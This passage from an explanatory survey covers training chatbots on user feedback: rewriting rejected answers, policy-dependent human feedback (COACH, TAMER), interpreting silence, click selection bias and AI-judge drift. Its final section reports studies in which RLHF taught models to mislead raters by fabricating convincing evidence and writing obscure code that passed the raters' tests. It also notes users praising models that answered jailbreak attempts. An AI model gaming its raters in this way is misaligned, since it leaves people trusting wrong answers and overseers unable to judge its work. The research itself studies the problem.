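2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "the user prefers concise and direct answers".
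3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected output.
4. GPT-4 writes the preferred output, with the summary of the user's wishes as an additional instruction.

In another version, the model being trained writes both outputs, one with the summary and one without. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's choices between answers instead of user feedback. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a stronger model.

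| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Training on user corrections beat training on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, usually by about 2 points. Most of the improvement over the original models appeared with either dataset, so it probably came more from GPT-4's writing and judgement than from the users.

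*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes a similar approach to rewriting, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rewrite unsatisfactory answers under the guidance of the user's messages. To avoid training a Llama model on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' side of the WildChat conversations. As a result, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may describe a fault that Llama's new answer doesn't have. For mathematics, the researchers simulated users who pointed out a mistaken step without giving the correct one.

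Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *DRIFT* that users in real conversations often show dissatisfaction but rarely say they are satisfied. Their method uses answers that disappointed real users as the rejected outputs and samples the preferred outputs from the current policy as it improves. Trained on WildFeedback and UltraFeedback data, models with 14 billion parameters improved by up to 7.61% on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and by up to 12.29% in AlpacaEval 2 win rate. They outperformed models trained with repeated rounds of DPO. The preferred outputs are easy to sample, but no user has approved them, so the method depends on the current policy usually writing something better than the answer the user rejected.

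#### Learning from the message itself

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't write a new answer at all. They show the model the original prompt together with the user's next message, and measure how the message changes the probability of each token in the answer that the user has already received. If $p_i$ is the probability of the answer's $i$-th token before the model sees the message and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards, the token's advantage is

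$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in its context, the model still assigns a high probability to "YES" but not to the words after it. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, that token's advantage is −1.79, and training makes the model less likely to continue the sentence. An ordinary rejection would have penalised "YES" as well.

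The method doesn't need a classifier to decide which messages contain feedback. If the user changes the subject, the new message should barely affect the probabilities, so the advantages stay close to zero.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which gave about 50,000 combinations of prompt, answer and next message. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following precise instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and two Olmo models gained 1.8 points or less. The training was off-policy because the answers in the data came from older OpenAI models, so the method may do better on a model's own conversations.

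In *feedback-conditional training*, the method of Luo and colleagues, the model receives a prompt together with a piece of feedback and learns to produce the answer that received that feedback. Bad answers are useful too, as examples of what earns criticism. After training, the developer puts praise in front of the prompt, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn it. The ideal result is PMPO's target distribution with the comment in place of an approval, so each answer has a probability proportional to its original probability times its chance of receiving that comment. Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and "I don't know" 0.1, and their chances of receiving the comment "correct" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Asking for a "correct" answer then gives "Canberra" 92% and "Sydney" 8%.

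Luo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The feedback came from GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model asked to imitate both casual users and professional reviewers. Training on stored answers raised Qwen's average accuracy on five tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. In a second stage, Qwen wrote new answers in response to praise, received new feedback and trained on it, raising accuracy to 38.7%. Training with GRPO, which used numerical scores from the same AI judge, reached 38.4%.

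The model had learned to link feedback to the quality of an answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it scored 68.5% when the developer asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. In smaller runs, accuracy was 32.8% with feedback in the style of ordinary users and 35.3% with feedback in the reviewers' style. An AI wrote the user-style feedback, and feedback from real users may be harder to learn from.

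### Wishes that the first prompt did not contain

Some corrections point out a failure that the model could have avoided, as when the user who wanted only YES or NO had said so in the prompt. Others add new information. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, gets a good explanation for adults, and replies, "It's for my eight-year-old," which the model couldn't have known. If the developer records the first answer as rejected and a child's version as the better answer to the original prompt, training will push the model towards writing for children whenever anyone asks about vaccines.

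Shi and colleagues found signs of this in their own data when they asked GPT-4 to choose the better answer in a sample of their pairs. Without the summary of the user's wishes, GPT-4 often chose the ordinary answer over the supposedly preferred one. With the summary, it chose the preferred answer in more than 70% of the pairs that GPT-4 had written. The researchers conclude that a judge needs to know what the user wanted. But if a judge can't recognise the better answer without knowing the user's wishes, a model that has only the prompt can't be expected to produce it. Part of the effect may also come from GPT-4's bias towards its own usual style.

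Learning to anticipate wishes is useful when most people share them. If nearly everyone who asks for a summary then asks for a shorter one, the model should write shorter summaries. Opposite wishes also tend to cancel out over many conversations. But satisfied users mostly move on without comment. If 90 of 100 people are happy with the adult explanation and say nothing, while five of the other ten ask for a child's version, all the recorded corrections favour the child's version. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user who wrote the message. That user may not be typical of the people who send that prompt.

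A developer can reduce the problem by treating faults and new wishes differently. WildFeedback's criteria distinguish factual errors from complaints about style and requests for revision. The developer can count a factual error against the original answer but add a new wish to the prompt, so that the model learns to write for an eight-year-old when someone mentions one. Feedback-conditional training is similar, since it keeps the comment with the answer as part of the input. It is also reasonable to remember the wish for that user if they return, and Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this kind of personal adaptation with simulated users.

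Shi and colleagues used another filter when they built their test set. They grouped similar prompts and wishes and kept the examples whose wishes were most like the others in their group. The same filter could remove unusual wishes from training data, but it would also ignore people with unusual needs.

A rejection can also be undeserved when the model was right to refuse the user's request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such cases among their rejections, about 0.3% of their data, and corrected them. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored the refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless prompts that merely sounded sensitive, the share of cases in which it scored the helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

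### Which prompts go into training

Even if every label is correct for its prompt, the collection of prompts determines what training improves. The objective is an average over prompts,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x)\, J_x(\pi),$$

where $J_x$ is how well the policy does on prompt $x$ and $\rho(x)$ is that prompt's share of the training data. Imagine an update that improves casual conversation by 2 points and worsens mathematics by 3. If half the prompts are mathematics, the average falls by 0.5, so training avoids the update. If only 10% are mathematics, the average rises by 1.5, and training accepts it.

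Training on prompts from deployment makes the model better at what its users ask, which is usually the purpose. In Nie and colleagues' live test, for example, prompts from recent traffic raised engagement. But labelled prompts are not a representative sample of that traffic. WildFeedback includes only conversations in which the user reacted, and the paper warns that it over-represents dissatisfied people. Filtering by reward can skew the sample further. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the answers with the highest raw scores, they kept more answers to prompts that already had good answers than when they subtracted each prompt's baseline first. A developer who filters by raw score may therefore remove the difficult prompts that the model most needs to practise.

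Qwen3-4B may show a mild case of this kind of trade-off in experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 8.2 points, but its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The drop could also be noise, since the larger Qwen3-8B improved on both.

A KL penalty gives less protection here than it seems to, because training normally computes it only on the model's answers to prompts in the current batch. If the batches contain no mathematics, the model can get worse at mathematics without any penalty.

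Developers usually address this by keeping some of the original prompts in the training data. In the example above, training does not make the harmful update as long as more than 40% of the prompts are mathematics. A smaller share would be enough if the developer gave those prompts more weight. Old labels for the original prompts may be for answers that the model no longer writes, so it is better to sample new answers and label them with a checker or reward model. If neither is available, the developer can apply only the KL penalty to the original prompts, since the penalty needs no labels.

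Pretraining text can serve the same purpose for abilities that no set of prompts covers well, such as knowledge of rare subjects or less common languages. The developer adds the ordinary next-token loss on a sample of that text, so the total loss rises if the model gets worse at predicting it. Both remedies use computation and slow learning from the new labels, so the right amount depends on how much of the model's earlier behaviour the developer wants to preserve.

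## How people approve, reject and stay silent as a model learns

*Policy-dependent feedback* is feedback whose sign or size depends on how the learner has been behaving, as well as on the output being judged. For example, a teacher may praise a clumsy paragraph from a struggling pupil but send the same paragraph back to the best writer in the class. A program that checks answers gives the same output the same verdict, whichever model wrote it. If people label chatbot answers as the teacher does, an approval from last year may not mean the same thing as an approval today.

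### One step, three verdicts

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Workers rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each worker trained only one kind of dog. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the workers rated the same first step.

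| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to approve the step when it was an improvement and reject it when it wasn't. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not a change from approval to rejection.

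Ratings for the bad dog differed significantly from those for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings also varied widely within each group, so some workers didn't follow the pattern. The researchers made the comparison easy by telling workers how well their dog had been trained and showing them examples, whereas chatbot users get no such briefing.

### Reading a label as an advantage

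MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback of this kind resembles an advantage, since it compares an action with what the learner usually does. Suppose the trainer values the route through the green squares at 0, the detour at 5 and the shortest permitted route at 10. The advantages then change as the dog learns:

| Stage | Chance of green, detour, shortest | Average value | Advantage of green | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest |
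|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Middle | 10%, 80%, 10% | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

The detour deserves praise early on, no comment in the middle and criticism late. By the end, the shortest route is still as good, but its advantage has almost disappeared. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantages therefore praises large improvements more than small ones, stops praising a habit once the learner has it, and approves a middling action only until the learner can do better.

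The workers' ratings don't fit this exactly. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet workers gave it −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for not improving.

How a learner interprets labels matters more as they accumulate. Suppose a trainer approved the detour 20 times while the dog was performing badly and later rejected it five times. The trainer also approved the shortest route eight times, then stayed silent the next 12 times because the dog had learned it. If an approval counts as +1, a rejection as −1 and silence as 0, the detour averages 0.6 and the shortest route 0.4. A learner that treats these averages as fixed rewards will go back to the detour. A learner that treats each label as an advantage, and applies it when the trainer gives it, will not go back, because the early approvals moved it away from the green squares and the later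 rejections moved it off the detour.

#### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built this interpretation into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, a policy acts and a second model, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, a person takes the critic's place. After an action $a$ in situation $s$, the update to the policy's weights $\theta$ is

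$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the person's feedback. This is the REINFORCE update with feedback in place of the reward.

The update leads to a local optimum if the feedback $f$ equals, on average, the action's long-term value minus some amount that doesn't depend on the action. An advantage meets that condition. As praise fades, $f$ gets smaller and the policy changes less, and silence leaves it unchanged. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels meet the condition only roughly, because they give the sign of an advantage but not its size.

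#### TAMER

An older method, TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), treats feedback as a measurement of something fixed. According to the survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, it fits a function $\hat H$ to all the feedback so far,

$$\hat H = \arg\min_H \sum_t \big[H(s_t, a_t) - f_t\big]^2,$$

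and then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

With this method, mild praise can make an action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They used a burst of rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after a single reward for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below that for driving. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

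The researchers also used COACH to train the robot to perform five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for, so the comparison doesn't show how ordinary users would fare. In tests with simulated feedback, each algorithm's success depended on whether the feedback matched its assumptions.

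Like TAMER, a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels assumes that people's standards stay the same, since it fits one fixed function to labels from different times. KTO also treats a stored approval as permanently valid. If users' standards rise as a chatbot improves, the older labels teach it a lower standard. A similar problem arises in reward shaping, which adds an extra reward to help an agent learn. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classic guarantees for this method apply to fixed signals, whereas human feedback shifts during training.

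#### What the trainer has to see

Feedback can equal an advantage only if the trainer knows what the policy usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues say that, strictly, the trainer would have to look inside the learner to know this, but that in practice trainers estimate it by watching the learner.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, took this into account when they extended COACH to neural networks. Their agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. The agent always took its most likely action instead of sampling one, because trainers found a random mixture of actions hard to judge. This departs from the mathematics behind the update, which assumes sampled actions.

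Their method also reuses old feedback and applies importance weighting to correct for changes in how often the policy takes each action. The weighting doesn't correct for changes in the trainer's judgment, so an early approval of the detour still counts as approval even if the same trainer would now reject the detour.

Chatbot users are in a worse position than these trainers because most see one answer to each prompt, and their expectations may come from an earlier version or a competitor's product. Labels from thousands of people therefore reflect many different standards. A developer can at least record which version produced each answer and compare that answer's labels with the version's usual approval rate on similar prompts.

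### The tendency to approve

Trainers in experiments tend to give more praise than criticism, and some praise poor performance. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes a study by Knox and Stone in which people trained an agent to play Tetris. The agent played terribly, but 17% of the trainers kept giving it positive feedback.

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) had 14 people teach a simulated robot using only the words "yes" and "no". A second participant, who didn't know the task, secretly steered the robot by listening to the teacher. Teachers said "yes" significantly more often overall, and the difference was also significant for five of the 14 individually. They may have been lenient, but a robot that follows instructions may also deserve more praise than criticism.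 Teachers said "no" more loudly and with more energy, a difference that is lost if every word is counted equally, as it is when people give feedback by clicking.

Eggers and colleagues tested whether people praise a robot more when it looks cute. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm and pressed one key for good moments and another for bad ones. They gave an average of 1.71 approvals per rejection when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a face with large, low-set eyes. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Even the plain robot got more approvals than rejections, although half the recordings showed failures.

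#### Loops of praise

A surplus of praise is a particular problem for a learner that tries to maximise it. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to reach a charging dock, giving +1 for each step towards it, −0.5 for each step away and +5 for arriving, which ends the session. From four steps away, the direct route earns 9. Stepping forwards and then backwards earns 0.5, so 19 repetitions earn more than docking, and the robot can continue indefinitely. Eggers and colleagues call this a "positive reward circuit". If the trainer is reluctant to criticise and lets the backward steps go unpenalised, each repetition earns 1 instead of 0.5.

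TAMER avoids such loops by using only the predicted feedback for the next action, not the total over time. True advantages remove the incentive to loop, because they average to zero over the policy's own actions. In the early stage of the dog example, the average is 0.9 × (−0.75) + 0.05 × 4.25 + 0.05 × 9.25 = 0.

Trainers who lean towards praise give feedback that averages above zero. Adding the same amount to every rating has the same effect as lowering the baseline. This does little harm when a model learns from fresh actions, but it makes a model trained on stored outputs imitate whatever people labelled. If a trainer praises everything equally, as some of the Tetris trainers may have done, the feedback doesn't show which action was better.

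Eggers and colleagues propose randomly turning some approvals into rejections when a trainer seems too generous. In a few trials on a simple grid game, this helped a TAMER agent that received too much praise. But their method detects generosity by comparing the feedback with the game's own reward, and a developer who had such a reward for a chatbot would have less need for human labels.

### What silence means

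Most outputs get no label, and how to interpret that depends on the trainer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Loftin and others found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, and some hardly respond at all. Silence from the first kind of trainer suggests a mistake, while silence from the second suggests a correct action.

Loftin and colleagues' method, *strategy-aware Bayesian learning* (SABL), treats silence as evidence. Ignoring accidental key presses, if a trainer stays silent with probability $m_+$ after a right action and $m_-$ after a wrong one, then by Bayes' rule silence multiplies the odds that the action was right by $m_+/m_-$.

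A trainer who focuses on rewards might stay silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action initially has a 50% chance of being right, silence lowers that chance to 18%. If the two percentages are reversed, silence raises it to 82%. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, silence leaves the chance at 50%.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities in advance, but SABL can estimate them during training. In situations where explicit labels have made the right action clear, the trainer's silence after that action gives evidence about $m_+$. The learner can then use the estimate in situations where it has fewer labels.

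Instructions can also change what trainers mean by silence. When Cederborg and colleagues told their Pac-Man trainers that the agent would count silence as approval, or as rejection, the trainers used it that way. The agent did well only if it counted silence the same way.

SABL assumes that a trainer's habits don't depend on the policy, which MacGlashan and colleagues' results contradict. Suppose the trainer who focuses on rewards stops praising a learned habit and now stays silent after 95% of right actions. Silence is then almost uninformative, because it is about as likely after a right action as after a wrong one (0.95/0.90 is close to 1). A learner that has started to succeed but still assumes silence follows only 20% of right actions would treat it as strong evidence of failure.

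Developers of chatbots have interpreted silence in conflicting ways. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to predict when users would send a heart, and they counted silence as a zero. Hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often sent one to close a conversation warmly. A correct answer to a dry question may therefore have counted as a zero. The classifier also sometimes penalised proper refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward model.

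*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* suggests that silence can indicate approval. Only 1.25% of the user messages it analysed contained positive feedback, which it attributes to satisfied users often just leaving. Users who have given up also leave, so the end of a conversation doesn't by itself show whether the user was satisfied.

Some researchers look for feedback that people don't have to give deliberately. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use brain activity, including a characteristic signal about 200 milliseconds after a person sees an error. Measuring this activity requires electrodes on the scalp, so it can't replace a feedback button in an app.

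### Who clicks on a deployed chatbot

Studies have found that users rarely give voluntary feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public AI tool for reviewing research papers voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments it showed them.

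People give feedback much more often when asked directly. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants had agreed to give feedback after each completed analysis, and submitted 96 reports for 111 conversations. The low rates elsewhere are therefore probably due more to the effort of interrupting one's work than to a lack of opinions.

The evidence is mixed on whether users who click are more satisfied than those who don't. The paper-review tool received 407 votes up and 283 down, but in the written messages at Google, an automated classifier marked about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers need to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by praising a good one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that its thumbs data may over-represent very good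 and very bad exchanges relative to the ordinary ones that make up most of a chatbot's work.

#### Why the clicks can't reveal their own bias

Suppose 10,000 answers receive 40 approvals and 60 rejections. All three of these explanations fit the counts exactly:

| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |
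| 20% | 2% | 0.75% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) studied this problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took answers that GPT-4 had scored for quality and simulated users whose clicks depended on the topic and on how satisfied they were. The raw approval rate differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. Grouping answers by topic and adding rough prior knowledge of how often people click reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Without that knowledge, their statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points.

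To get the necessary knowledge, an operator needs evidence from outside the feedback, for example from asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan say that the feedback itself is enough, because an operator can observe how often approvals arrive and how far rejections outnumber them. But the ratio of rejections to approvals is the same in every row of the table, which suggests otherwise. The simulation also assumed that dissatisfied users click more often, so it isn't evidence that they do.

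This kind of selection affects training as well as measurement. If dissatisfied users click six times as often as satisfied ones, KTO with equal weights raises the probability of an answer only when more than 86% of its readers are satisfied. A developer who knew the ratio could correct for it by giving each approval six times the weight of a rejection. But no single weight works if the ratio varies by topic, and the pattern of hearts at Meta suggests it may.

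The people who do click can still judge answers accurately, even if their labels are a biased sample. False alarms, nitpicks and unreasonable requests for detail made up 71% of the rejected comments from the paper-review tool, so most of those comments really were unhelpful.

### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for approval and rejection in users' follow-up messages. They used WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection, whose conversations come mostly from people trying out and comparing models. They labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand. Complaints, rephrasings and requests for clarification were common, especially later in conversations, while praise was rare.

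Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for fulfilling requests the models should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the feedback in several ways. One was KTO, with praise as approval and complaints as rejection. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate, either from the prompt alone or with the user's complaint in view. An AI judge scored the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. With WildChat data, the scores were:

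| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

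KTO improved Mistral but had little effect on Vicuna. Training on the content of complaints raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the realistic requests in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows the instructions less closely.

Some of the noise came from the method of finding feedback. GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into praise, complaint or neither, and it agreed with the hand labels only 55% of the time on complete conversations, so many of the labels used for KTO were probably wrong. Feedback given with a button avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be classified.

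#### Feedback that an AI judge misses

Don-Yehiya, whose earlier work Liu and colleagues had built on, replied with two co-authors in September 2026. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and that AI judges failed to notice the improvement. To get cases with a known fault, they had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each of a set of good answers to difficult prompts, such as deleting a crucial condition from a database command. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback. The share of revisions that fixed the planted error was:

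| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs down. A bare rejection helped, but much less than an explanation, and it helped the weaker model more. In this test the rejection was always deserved, which isn't true of users' clicks.

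With real complaints from public conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because the AI judge that assessed the revisions agreed with a human check only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Judging whether a revision dealt with the complaint also favours the version written with the complaint in view.

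The researchers then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both revisions but not the feedback, and asked which was better. They measured how often this judge chose the fixed answer when only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, counting ties as misses. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it did so 55% of the time with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. For Qwen's, the figures were 81% and 54%. Revisions written without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and the judge often chose them.

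Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the models share. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions correctly 88% of the time when Qwen could fix the error unaided, but 72% when Qwen had needed feedback. If a model can't find an error, a similar model will probably also struggle to recognize a fix. User feedback may therefore be most valuable where an AI judge finds no benefit.

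The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest because they tested different things. Liu and colleagues trained models on unfiltered feedback and measured general ability, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model and measured whether a revision fixed a particular fault. They first removed complaints that expressed only a personal wish, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which left 48% of the real complaints. Judge bias could account for some of the weak results on WildBench, but nobody has tested this by retraining the models and having people check the answers. The evidence so far supports using specific complaints about real faults more than it supports using praise or unfiltered complaints.

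### AI judges with a history

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, which can also be influenced by earlier judgements. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements about computer code, online comments and meals. Each model judged an item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were either 90% "yes" or 90% "no".

The earlier verdicts pulled the next one in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. Verdicts shifted roughly twice as much on items a model was unsure about as on items it always judged the same way. A history of mostly "no" had 1.52 times the effect of a history of mostly "yes", and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Even an equal mix of verdicts pushed the models towards "no". About 7% of the responses were unreadable, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the overall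 effect almost disappears.

An AI judge that has just rejected ten answers is more likely to reject the eleventh. MacGlashan and colleagues found the opposite in people, as workers who had watched a dog perform badly rated a middling step more highly. The situations differ, since the workers watched one learner and the AI judge saw unrelated items. But if a developer has a judge rate a weak policy's answers in one long conversation, the judge may wrongly reject the occasional good answers, which the policy most needs to learn from. Temkit's remedy is to start a new conversation for every item. If that is too expensive, the developer can mix items likely to pass with items likely to fail, though the judge will still drift somewhat towards rejection.

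## When training on approval teaches a model to please its raters

Training on approval labels makes a model more likely to write whatever raters approve. This usually improves its answers, but if raters approve a bad answer more often than a good one, training moves the model towards the bad answer, and nothing in the labels marks this as a mistake. The model doesn't need to intend this, because some of its sampled answers happen to flatter the user or fail to mention an error, and training makes those answers more common if raters approve them more often.

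Let $p$ be the chance that a rater approves an output, and $q$ the chance that a careful judge with all the facts would approve it. Averaged over the policy's outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \mathbb{E}[p - q].$$

Training raises the left-hand side, whichever term on the right the increase comes from. Early on, a model can usually gain a lot by improving its answers. As that gets harder, widening the gap between $p$ and $q$ may become the easier way to earn approval.

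Raters' approval can differ from an answer's quality because they miss an error, because they like something that doesn't serve their interests, or because the model's answers change what they believe or want. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Errors that raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to solve programming problems.

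The rewards in this training were computed automatically. For the reading questions, they came from one of two learned reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other was trained on data from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own, and because its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) about as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

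People then judged one output at a time, so their verdicts were close to approval and rejection labels. Thirty-five recruits with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
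|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's verdicts | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Each reading question had two options, and after training with the first reward model, people did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

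The evaluators worked just as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading questions with both the original and trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

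The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet its mistake was easier to find because the code was clearly organised.

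The time limits probably matter a lot. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need around fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Current models are also far more capable, so the exact percentages are of historical interest. But chatbot users rarely spend even three minutes checking an answer before rating it, and a more capable model can make errors that take longer to find.

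#### What the rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what happened. A ChatGPT user, for example, can press thumbs up on a summary of web pages without having seen the pages. Let $J$ be the average true value of what a policy does, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that raters would estimate from what they see. If $\bar E^+$ is the average amount by which they overestimate and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate, then

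$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

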